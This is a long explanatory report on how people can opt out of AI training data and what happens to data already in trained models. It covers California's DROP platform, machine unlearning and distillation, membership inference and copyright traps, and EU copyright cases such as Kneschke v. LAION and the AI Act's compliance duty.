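| Bought it from a broker in 2025 | None on the developer's copy |
| Scrapes her public blog | None, if the developer isn't a data broker |
| Collects it when she uses the developer's chatbot | None, because she gave the data to the developer directly |

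The rule in the second row differs from EU law. DROP's regulations require a broker to tell its contractors to delete the data but do not require it to notify past customers, whereas Article 19 of the GDPR requires notice to anyone who received the data.

Scraping is probably the most important gap in California's deletion platform for AI training. Even if the developer were a registered broker, it could keep information that is exempt because it is public, which is the kind of information Meta's form covers.

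A second California law will close part of the gap. From 1 January 2027, ordinary businesses must delete personal information they obtained from third parties as well as information they collected from the consumer (CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026)). The law also lets them keep suppression lists. An AI developer that bought Lucía's profile in 2025 might have to delete it under this law, but she would have to find the developer and write to it herself. California's general privacy law excludes much public information, so the change may have little effect on scraped pages.

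### Namesakes and misspellings

DROP's combined list is designed to avoid confusing people with the same name. During the drafting of the regulations, a commenter warned that brokers could delete the wrong person's data because many names are common. CalPrivacy disagreed, and a simple calculation supports its position for this list. If 40 women called Maria Garcia lived in one ZIP code, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years, the chance that a given one shared her full date of birth with another would be about 1 in 560.

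Such precise matching also misses some records. If each of the four details in a broker's record has a 95% chance of matching what Lucía entered, and errors are independent, all four match only 81% of the time. A broker could miss her because she has moved, married or placed an order as "Lucy". DROP would then show "record not found", the same result she would see if the broker had nothing about her. Adding old email addresses and phone numbers would improve her chances of a match.

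Shared details cause a different problem. If Lucía and her brother share a phone number and a broker links it to both of them, the broker can't tell which one made the request. It must stop selling both people's data, but it doesn't have to delete either's.

These errors would be worse in scraped text, which usually has no birthday or ZIP code beside a name. If Jonas asked a developer to exclude every page that mentions "Jonas Weber", the developer would also remove pages about other men with that name and miss pages that call him "J. Weber". CNIL suggests that developers anticipate this problem by asking people for further details.

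### Faces without names

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with text, scraped from the web for training AI. The researchers found personal information in it and consider what privacy laws may require of those who build the dataset and those who use it later. If CommonPool contained Jonas's portrait with the caption "man in a blue coat", a search for his name or email address would miss it, and looking through the whole collection at one second per image would take a person about 400 years.

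Face recognition software could do the search using a photograph that Jonas supplies. But it would have to analyse everyone else's face to find his, and the GDPR gives special protection to data that identifies people in this way. If the software also wrongly matched one unrelated face in a million, a search of a billion faces would return about 1,000 pictures of other people, compared with 21 copies of the portrait.

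A dataset holder may also have blurred the faces to protect people's privacy. CNIL says the holder doesn't have to keep the originals just to answer requests. Blurring reduces the harm to Jonas but makes it harder for him to find out whether he is in the dataset.

CNIL's most practical suggestion is that the developer index its data by web address and ask Jonas where his information appeared. This would work well for a few pages he knows about, but he would have to find every copy of the portrait himself, which is also the weakness of Spawning's registry.

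## When the data is already in a trained model

Deleting the photographer's essay from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. The essay may also influence later models whose datasets never contained it, because developers often use old models to build new ones.

A single essay usually has little influence on a trained model. Most large language models memorise some of their training text, but possibly only a very small amount, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025). An essay is more likely to be memorised if many sites have copied it.

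### Three routes to a later model

Suppose a developer trains Model A in 2024 on a dataset that includes the essay. The photographer opts out in 2025, and the developer deletes every copy it holds. It then builds two more models:

```
Essay in the 2024 dataset
       |
       v
  Model A (2024) --- 1. old parameters ---> Model B (2026)
       |                                         |
       | 2. distillation                         | 3. synthetic data
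       |                                         |
       +----------> Model C (2027) <-------------+
```

1. *Continued training.* Model B starts with Model A's parameters, and the developer trains it further on new data. Nothing in this process specifically reverses what Model A learned from the essay.
2. *Distillation.* The developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the student learns to match those probabilities. If Model A has memorised the essay's phrase "north light forgives", it might give "forgives" a probability of 60% after "north light", compared with 0.1% for a model that never read the essay. Model C can learn the 60% if "north light" appears in the text used for distillation.
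3. *Synthetic data.* Model B writes articles and exercises that become training text for Model C. If one of them repeats or paraphrases the essay, Model C learns from it.

Synthetic text has no web address linking it to the photographer, so a robots.txt check would miss it. The developer could compare the text with fingerprints of opted-out works, which would catch long copied passages but few paraphrases.

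The essay can also influence another company's model through distillation or synthetic data. A second developer that trains on Model A's answers may never learn that the photographer opted out.

### Retraining and sharded training

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two goals that people often confuse. *Removal* eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. *Suppression* makes unwanted output less likely and may leave the parameters' knowledge in place. Each remedy achieves a different mixture of the two:

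| Remedy | What it removes | Cost | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The influence of every copy the developer finds | A full training run | Lasts if new data and any teacher models are also clean |
| Sharded training | The same | Part of a training run, and possibly a weaker model | Lasts on the same conditions |
| Unlearning | Some of the model's ability to use the text | A short extra training run | Uncertain, since traces can remain in the parameters |
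| Unlearning followed by distillation | More of those traces | 60–80% of retraining in small tests | More likely to last |
| Output filter | Nothing from the model | A check on every answer | None unless the developer filters the next model too |

Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" for removing data. To remove the photographer's essay, which is perhaps 3,000 tokens long, from a model like Apertus, the developer would have to process 15 trillion tokens again. The developer could wait and handle many requests in one run, as CNIL suggests.

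Even retraining doesn't guarantee that the new model won't produce something similar. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its developers used no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey. The dataset included personal photographs, such as ones from Disney World.

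Sharded training reduces the amount of work the developer must repeat. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes the method, known as SISA:

1. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each.
2. It feeds each model its shard in slices and saves the parameters before adding each slice.
3. To answer a question, it combines the answers of all the models.
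4. When someone opts out, it goes back to the parameters saved before the slice with their data and retrains only that shard's model from there.

With 20 equal shards, removing one copy of the essay requires at most 5% of the original work. But if the developer had scattered 21 copies at random, the copies would be in 13 of the 20 shards on average. Putting near-identical documents in the same shard would avoid this, but it wouldn't help with requests from many different people, since 100 unrelated documents would probably be in all or almost all the shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also identifies simultaneous requests as a weakness of SISA.

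The larger problem with SISA is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA preserves accuracy on simple tasks but must be combined with other methods on complex ones. A developer also has to choose SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to it.

### How well unlearning works

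Unlearning methods usually start with the trained model. A common one, gradient difference, trains it further on two sets of text at once, so that it predicts the opted-out text worse and other text as well as before. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, and the model may stop reproducing the opted-out text.

The effect of unlearning can weaken when the developer *quantizes* the model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Suppose unlearning changes a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33. If the quantized model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that quantization harms forgetting more than it harms the model's general usefulness. They reduce the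 problem by changing only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests another new method by reducing the unlearned models' parameters to four bits each. On MUSE, a benchmark that asks models to forget news articles or books, lower scores mean that less of the material remains:

| What the test measures | Before compression | After compression |
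|---|---|---|
| News: word-for-word recall | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News: knowledge of the content | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books: word-for-word recall | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Books: knowledge of the content | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The paper describes word-for-word recall as low even after compression, which is fair. But the knowledge score for news rose by almost half, so a developer should test the compressed version it plans to release.

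Some evaluations examine a model's internal states instead of relying on its answers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers 12 methods, four language models and three benchmarks. It sorts the methods into four groups, none of which cleanly removes the target material: those that change almost nothing, those that partly target the right material, those that mostly damage related material, and those that damage the model generally. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audits eight methods by translating the models' internal states into words, because a model can pass an output test while the knowledge is still recoverable.

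A relearning test checks for such traces by training the model briefly on the material it was supposed to forget. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which examines 150 unlearned models, uses a single pass through the material. If the model learns it much faster than a model that never saw it, some of the knowledge was probably still there. The traces matter to the photographer mainly because Model B would inherit them from Model A. Relearning is no great threat to her as an attack, since anyone who can carry it out already has her essay.

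### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the clearest evidence that a model's old parameters can retain knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost the same answers.

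When the researchers then trained the formerly bilingual model and its teacher on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random parameters and imitated the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did, because its parameters held none of the bilingual model's hidden knowledge of Korean.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a remedy. They first applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a fresh one, which resisted relearning much better than unlearning alone. A cheaper version, UNDO, partly scrambles the old parameters instead of replacing them:

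new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. Higher values of α removed more traces but required more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation.

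The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, a larger, more realistic model. UNDO made weapons-related knowledge harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled the model on too little text.

In the family of three models, the developer should therefore unlearn the essay from Model A before using it as a teacher. This approach is promising, but Lee and colleagues used it to remove whole skills, such as Korean or multiplication. A single essay would be harder to isolate because it shares most of its words and facts with other texts. Their method also can't remove anything the teacher still displays after unlearning.

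### Output filters

An output filter is software that checks an answer before the user sees it. If Model A begins to reproduce the essay, the filter can block the answer. A developer can add a filter without retraining the model, but must keep some record of what to block, as with a suppression list.

Filters for exact passages are fairly simple. Filters for paraphrases or a person's private details more often miss text they should block and block text they shouldn't. The filter is part of the service around the model, so it has no effect on someone who downloads the parameters and runs the model alone. If Model B's articles are added to Model C's dataset without passing through the filter, they can bring the essay's text into that dataset.

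### Orders to delete models

A regulator or court can order a developer to destroy a model instead of repairing it. The US Federal Trade Commission required this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The agency alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos.

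The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, and says the settlement was apparently the FTC's first of its kind. Among the three models in the family, that wording would probably cover Model B, which Model A's parameters helped to create. It might also cover Model C, though a developer could argue that learning from another model's answers isn't the same as using the original data.

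In March 2022, a court approved a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC said the companies had collected data from children as young as eight without parental permission. They had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. But as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out, the agency never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data. The case shows that the agency was willing to demand deletion, but it is weak evidence of how deletion would work for a large language model with many later models built from it.

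Anthropic's settlement with book authors requires the company to destroy files but not models. The authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the settlement, which covers 482,460 works. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) puts the deadline at 30 days after final judgment or after any duty to preserve evidence ends, and says Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three notices of appeal filed in August. If the appeals extend the duty to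 preserve evidence, the files may still exist.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge rejected one objector's request to delete Anthropic's AI models and another's request that the company stop training on scanned books, because both were beyond the scope of the settlement. The order also quotes Anthropic's statement that no part of either pirate library was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. If that is true, deleting those models would not have removed the influence of the pirated files. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released commercially.

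The payment under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) doesn't give Anthropic a licence to train on the books. The agreement settles only claims about past conduct, so authors can still sue over anything the company did after 25 August 2025 and over what its models produce.

### Does a model contain personal data?

How far the rights of Jonas, the man in the portrait, extend may depend on whether a model trained on information about him contains his personal data. If it does, he may be able to demand that the data be erased from the model. If it doesn't, his rights apply to the dataset and to how the system uses his data.

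Hamburg's data protection regulator took the second view in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, even though a chatbot built on it can produce some. The information in the model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). People could still request access, correction or deletion for the system's inputs and outputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position* explains.

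Denmark's regulator took a similar position. MoFo's *Do LLMs Store Personal Data?* (2024) adds that, on this view, a company could lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken the GDPR in training it. That would give developers less reason to respect objections before they train.

The main counterargument is that models can memorise personal information and, according to Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), reproduce it verbatim. If someone can get Jonas's address out of a model by asking the right question, it seems artificial to say that the model doesn't contain it. Hamburg's position is more convincing for the many people whose details a model never memorised than for those whose details it can repeat.

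In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, regulators must assess each model individually. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and the developer must document its case that the model is anonymous.

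Under the opinion, regulators can respond to unlawful training with fines, an order to retrain or, in some cases, an order to delete the model. The opinion doesn't settle what a single objector can demand. Bogen and colleagues say the application of the GDPR's right to erasure to models is still debated. Regardless, Jonas can still object to his stored data being used in the next model.

### Guessing from the model's behaviour

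Server logs can't show whether anyone trained on the photographer's essay, but a tester can look for evidence in the model itself, using a method called *membership inference*. A model usually predicts text better if it was trained on it, so the tester looks for unusually good predictions. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them.

The strongest methods deal with this by training many similar models, some with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models with up to about a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above one the model wasn't trained on. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

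Under typical training conditions, with each text used once, the score never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data.

A score of 0.7 is too low to support an accusation about one essay. If the results for texts used in training and for unused texts form two bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused texts would find only about 6% of the used ones. If a developer trained on 100 of 1,000 essays, the test would correctly flag about 6 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900.

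An outsider would usually do worse because she can't train 128 versions of a commercial model for comparison, as Hayes and colleagues did for most of their tests. Some simpler methods have reportedly scored about 0.8 in tests that compare texts from before and after a model's cut-off date. Those scores are unreliable because the model may only be recognising older topics and language.

According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), membership inference works much better on data used for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Researchers are also trying to combine weak evidence from many documents, which would help a newspaper with thousands of articles more than a photographer with one essay.

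Even a correct result would not show how the essay got into Model C. Its dataset might have contained a copy from another site, or it might have learned the text from Model A.

### Planting a marker

The photographer can make a test more reliable by preparing for it. She generates 1,000 random sentences, publishes one in her essay and keeps the other 999 private. After a new model comes out, she checks how well it predicts each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the published one, that sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. She doesn't need comparison models, but she needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

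The model has to memorize the marker strongly enough for it to be detected. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) by inserting invented sentences into books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They couldn't reliably detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, but they detected longer ones repeated 1,000 times with an AUC of 0.75.

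A developer that removes duplicates could delete most of those repetitions without knowing what they were for. The photographer could reduce this problem by using a different marker on each page and combining the results. Readers may also dislike an essay full of nonsense, although a website can hide the marker from them.

She should publish a new marker in the essay on the day she opts out. If tests show that a later model was trained on that marker, someone collected the essay after she opted out, though perhaps from a copy on another site. With an older marker, she couldn't tell whether the essay was collected after she opted out or came from a copy collected earlier.

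### Searching open data and reading EU summaries

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search the text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models and offers OLMoTrace, which finds long passages that a model's answer shares with that data. A long match may still come from a quotation or a licensed copy, and a search for exact words misses paraphrases. If the developer filtered the published data again before training, anyone checking for their work would need to search the final version.

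Even if the training data is private, outsiders may have a summary of it, because the EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary must list the top 10% of the domains the developer scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

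A developer that scraped 30 million domains would list only three million of them. Even if it scraped the photographer's small site, the list would probably omit it, so she could learn almost nothing from its absence. A newspaper is much more likely to find its domain, but the list doesn't show which articles the developer used or whether it excluded the pages that carried an opt-out. If the articles came through a public dataset, the summary may name only that dataset.

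The template also covers synthetic data and the models that produced it. Model C's summary might therefore name Model B, but the photographer would still have to find out what Model B had learned from Model A.

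## Copyright law: Kneschke v. LAION and the duty to comply

The Apertus developers chose to apply current opt-outs to old crawls. Whether the law requires this depends on the country. In the EU, a developer who trains on a work despite a valid rights reservation may infringe copyright. But the EU's top court hasn't decided whether a reservation made today covers a copy that a developer lawfully made earlier. In the United States, an opt-out has no such direct effect. The United Kingdom has shelved a plan to adopt the EU's approach.

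### What Article 4 allows

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining without asking or paying. The miner must have lawful access to the work, which a page open to everyone normally provides, and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception doesn't apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner. For material on the web, an introductory passage in the directive says the reservation must be machine-readable, and lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Terms and conditions are usually written in ordinary prose, so the examples left room for dispute about what counts as machine-readable.

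Article 4 permits copying but not publishing. A company that posts a collection of other people's essays online needs some other legal basis, and everyone who downloads the collection makes a new copy that needs its own justification.

Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations and for institutions such as libraries and museums. Rightsholders can't opt out of that one.

### One photograph in LAION's dataset

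Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION over one picture. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release published by an association of picture agencies, LAION took image links and descriptions from an American dataset and downloaded the pictures in the second half of 2021. LAION then used software to check whether each description matched its picture, and included only the links that passed in its own dataset.

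One of the images LAION downloaded was a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website, which prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The lawsuit is about this copy, which LAION made to check a caption, and not about training a model.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because LAION's copying fell under the research exception. The court didn't need to rule on the agency's notice but commented on it. According to a Dutch case note, *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), one comment concerned reservations made by a licence holder rather than the author. This matters to photographers who sell through agencies, because the agency controls the website. The court also suggested that a notice in ordinary language might count as machine-readable.

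According to the judgment, as reproduced by Dalloz Actualité (2024), Kneschke argued that text a person can read is also machine-readable, and that tools such as WebOpt-Out could in any case have recognised the notice.

### What "machine-readable" requires, and when

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that both the research exception and the general text and data mining exception covered LAION's copy. Comparing a picture with its caption counted as text and data mining, so the judges didn't have to decide whether training a generative model does too.

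On their reading, software must be able to act on a reservation as well as display it. The law firm Garrigues summarises the test as whether an automated process can detect the reservation and act on it without human interpretation. Kneschke lost on this point because he hadn't shown that the agency's notice met the standard in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture.

The date of the download matters because language models can now read a written ban on bots far more reliably than the software of 2021 could. If a court judged a 2026 download by the technology of 2026, the same notice might count as a valid opt-out. An opt-out can thus gain legal force over time, although this would still not make the 2021 download unlawful.

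The rule also creates a problem of proof, because a photographer who sues in 2030 over a copy made in 2026 may have to show what opt-out her site carried in 2026 and what kinds of opt-out crawlers could interpret that year. A dated copy of robots.txt would help with the first. The second is harder for an individual to prove, but much easier for a company that ran a crawler at the time.

Other courts have disagreed about the form a reservation must take. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) counts two earlier national rulings that addressed the question in substance, one Dutch and one Danish, and says they point in "markedly different directions". In the Dutch case, DPG Media v. HowardsHome, publishers had blocked several named AI crawlers in robots.txt, but the Amsterdam court did not accept this as a reservation against a different company. Under that approach, the photographer's rule for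 GPTBot would bind only OpenAI. The Apertus developers instead treated such rules as a refusal of AI training in general.

The Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal because the legal questions mattered beyond this case, heise online's *AI Training* reports. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. On 9 September, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the court was "poised" to refer the dispute to the Court of Justice of the EU, with questions about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research.

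LAION won on two independent grounds, so it could win again on the research exception alone. That would leave the meaning of "machine-readable" unsettled and confirm a large gap in the opt-out, because the Hamburg judges saw no objection to commercial developers using a research organisation's dataset. The gap is smaller for a dataset of links, because a commercial developer that follows LAION's links must download each picture itself, and the general exception, with its opt-out, applies to that download.

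### Does a new reservation reach an old copy?

Neither Hamburg ruling answers this question, since the agency's notice was already on its site when LAION downloaded the picture. Suppose instead that a developer in Germany copied the photographer's essay in 2023, when her site had no reservation. She adds a valid one in 2026. In 2027 the developer trains a new model on its stored copy. The argument that this infringes her copyright has five premises:

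1. The copy made in 2023 was lawful.
2. The reservation made in 2026 is valid.
3. Training in 2027 makes new copies of the essay.
4. Each new copy needs either her permission or an exception.
5. Article 4 doesn't cover a copy made after she has reserved her rights.

The first two are true by assumption, and the third has good support. According to a statement from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, training requires copying the data at least briefly into a computer's working memory, and developers usually also store it for longer and edit it. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to the EU's top court, likewise treats the use of works for training as involving acts of reproduction, both before and during training.

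The fourth premise follows from the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which gives authors control over reproduction whether "temporary or permanent". The directive exempts some fleeting copies made as part of a technical process, provided they have no economic significance of their own. A developer could invoke this exemption, and it might cover a copy held in working memory for a few milliseconds, but it fits poorly with a processed dataset that sits on a company's drives for months.

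Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. The German version of Article 4 permits "uses" only if the rightsholder has not reserved them, and those uses are reproductions. The Hamburg judges assessed the agency's notice as of the time of use. If each reproduction is a separate use, the relevant date for the new training run is 2027, and by then the photographer has refused.

The developer's best reply relies on the directive's permission to keep copies. A right to keep a copy for text and data mining would be of little use if the developer couldn't mine it. On this view, if the author hasn't objected when the developer first copies the essay, everything the developer later does with that copy for the same purpose is covered. Otherwise, a developer that collected billions of pages in good faith would have to check them all again before each training run, and its dataset could become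 partly unlawful overnight.

But the wording of the directive favours the photographer. One paragraph of Article 4 allows a developer to make copies, and another allows it to keep them. Permission to keep a file doesn't obviously include permission to copy it again. The developer's reading would also leave the limit on retention with very little effect, since a company that always plans another model would always need the data. Article 3, by contrast, lets research organisations keep copies for scientific research in general, including to verify results. The legislators could have used similar wording in Article 4 if they had wanted companies to have a lasting research library.

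The new-copies argument is therefore probably stronger, but its main authorities establish that training makes copies without deciding how a later reservation affects those copies. The retention argument rests on the directive's text and on practicality, and no ruling supports it.

The two readings differ in fewer situations than one might expect:

| What the developer does in 2027 | If each new copy counts | If lawful retention is enough |
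|---|---|---|
| Crawls the photographer's site again | Reservation applies | Reservation applies |
| Trains on its own copy from 2023 | Reservation applies | Reservation doesn't apply |
| Downloads another group's copy from 2023 | Reservation applies | Reservation probably applies, because this developer's first copy dates from 2027 |
| Builds on an old model without using the essay again | No new copy of the essay, unless the model contains one | The same |

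The third row concerns developers who start with Common Crawl's old files or an older public dataset. They can't say that they copied the essay before the refusal, but they could argue that they had no way to detect a refusal on a site they never visited. The directive refers to reserving the use of works, but a location-based opt-out doesn't reach a copy of the essay taken from someone else's blog. The photographer would have to argue that her reservation is valid even though no machine could find it from that blog.

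A Munich court's November 2025 ruling in GEMA v. OpenAI is relevant to the last row. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, and the court found that the models had memorised them. On that reasoning, memorised text can itself be a copy. According to the editors' summary on Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the court also held that the German exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made during training. If higher courts adopted that view, developers would need a licence for the training copies whether or not anyone had opted out. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

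### Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI arose when the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's summaries and the training of its models. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the publisher relies on a separate EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles.

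On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, advised them not to answer the two questions about training. CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of the court's press release, reports that he considers the questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training isn't an "online use", so the publisher's right wouldn't cover it anyway.

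Szpunar still addressed the hypothetical questions, but warned that he sometimes offers "a provisional view only" on them, which he may refine in later cases. He thinks Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Budapest Court of Appeal had already treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. Szpunar goes further by including the training itself, and he disagrees with the Munich court on this point.

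EU law also requires an exception to pass a three-step test: it must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal sale of the work and must not unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar thinks Article 4 passes when applied to training. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists some of the opinion's economic premises. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce income from it. He also expects negotiating licences one by one to be costly.

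Szpunar's comments on reservations are more generous to rightsholders than the Hamburg ruling. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that he names robots.txt as a common method and mentions Google-Extended. In his view, even a reservation in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it. He considers common standards ideal and thinks they are coming.

The mention of Google-Extended matters for old copies because Google still holds the pages for search. If the label is a valid reservation, a company can lawfully hold a copy for one purpose while the law forbids it to train on that copy. This doesn't settle the photographer's case, because a site might have used Google-Extended from the start, but it weakens the idea that only the moment of copying counts.

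Szpunar points to the training data summary that the AI Act requires as a way to check whether a developer has respected a reservation, but the summary would rarely help the owner of a small site.

The judges have begun deliberating and are free to disagree with Szpunar. If they accept his advice on the hypothetical questions, they may not rule on training or reservations. Kneschke's case could then be the next opportunity for a ruling, if the German court refers it. Szpunar gave his opinion 19 months after the Hungarian court's request reached Luxembourg. At the same pace, a request sent in October 2026 would produce an opinion in May 2028, and developers will have trained several generations of models by then.

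### The duty to comply under the AI Act

Copyright law leaves it to the photographer to sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act adds a public duty by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must provide for identifying and complying with Article 4 reservations, using state-of-the-art technologies where appropriate. According to an introductory passage in the Act, this duty should apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

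A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duty. Under its Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt, as quoted in slides from the web standards organisation W3C (2025). They also promise to comply with "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duty still applies to it.

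Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that a developer runs or has someone run on its behalf, but not datasets that an independent organisation has already collected. An earlier draft would have required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether other people's crawlers had followed robots.txt, but the final version left this out. A developer could therefore comply with Measure 1.3 while training on Common Crawl's files from 2019, without checking whether any of the sites in them have since opted out.

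The Act itself is broader, since Article 53 refers to reservations and doesn't mention crawlers. A policy that ignored reservations in downloaded datasets would be hard to reconcile with that wording. It is less clear whether such a policy must also cover refusals made after collection, because the policy has to ensure compliance with copyright law, and how that law applies to old copies is disputed.

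The code left open which other protocols signatories must recognise. In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on a list of generally agreed protocols, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. Candidates included TDMRep, TDM·AI and newer licensing formats. The Commission held a workshop with rightsholders and technology companies on 2 June 2026 and published a summary within about a week, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The list remained unfinished.

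Until an official list of protocols exists, the photographer's safest choice is robots.txt, the only protocol the code names. If she relies on metadata inside her pictures, a signatory can argue that nobody has yet agreed it must read that format. The list could also make old refusals lapse if the Commission later removed a protocol and signatories stopped checking for it, just as Microsoft will stop reading its older tags.

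The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The August 2027 deadline for older models applies here too. A company that signed the code must provide a contact point where the photographer can complain, but the Act doesn't entitle her to damages.

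### Who should carry the burden

Developers and rightsholders both want clearer rules, for different reasons. Bitkom (2026) considers it broadly agreed that Article 4 covers training, and wants guidance on the existing exceptions instead of a new duty to pay authors. According to Wolters Kluwer, LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without a risk of error. That demand is reasonable for a system that has to process billions of pages, but taken literally it would invalidate most opt-outs, because even robots.txt can be misread.

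*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the EU's opt-out a balanced approach, provided that reservations are standardised. Biga sees a trade-off between easier access for developers and larger direct benefits for data owners, and he points out that copyright still applies to what a finished model produces. That protects the photographer if a chatbot reproduces her essay, but not if the model only learned from it, which is what an opt-out from training is supposed to prevent.

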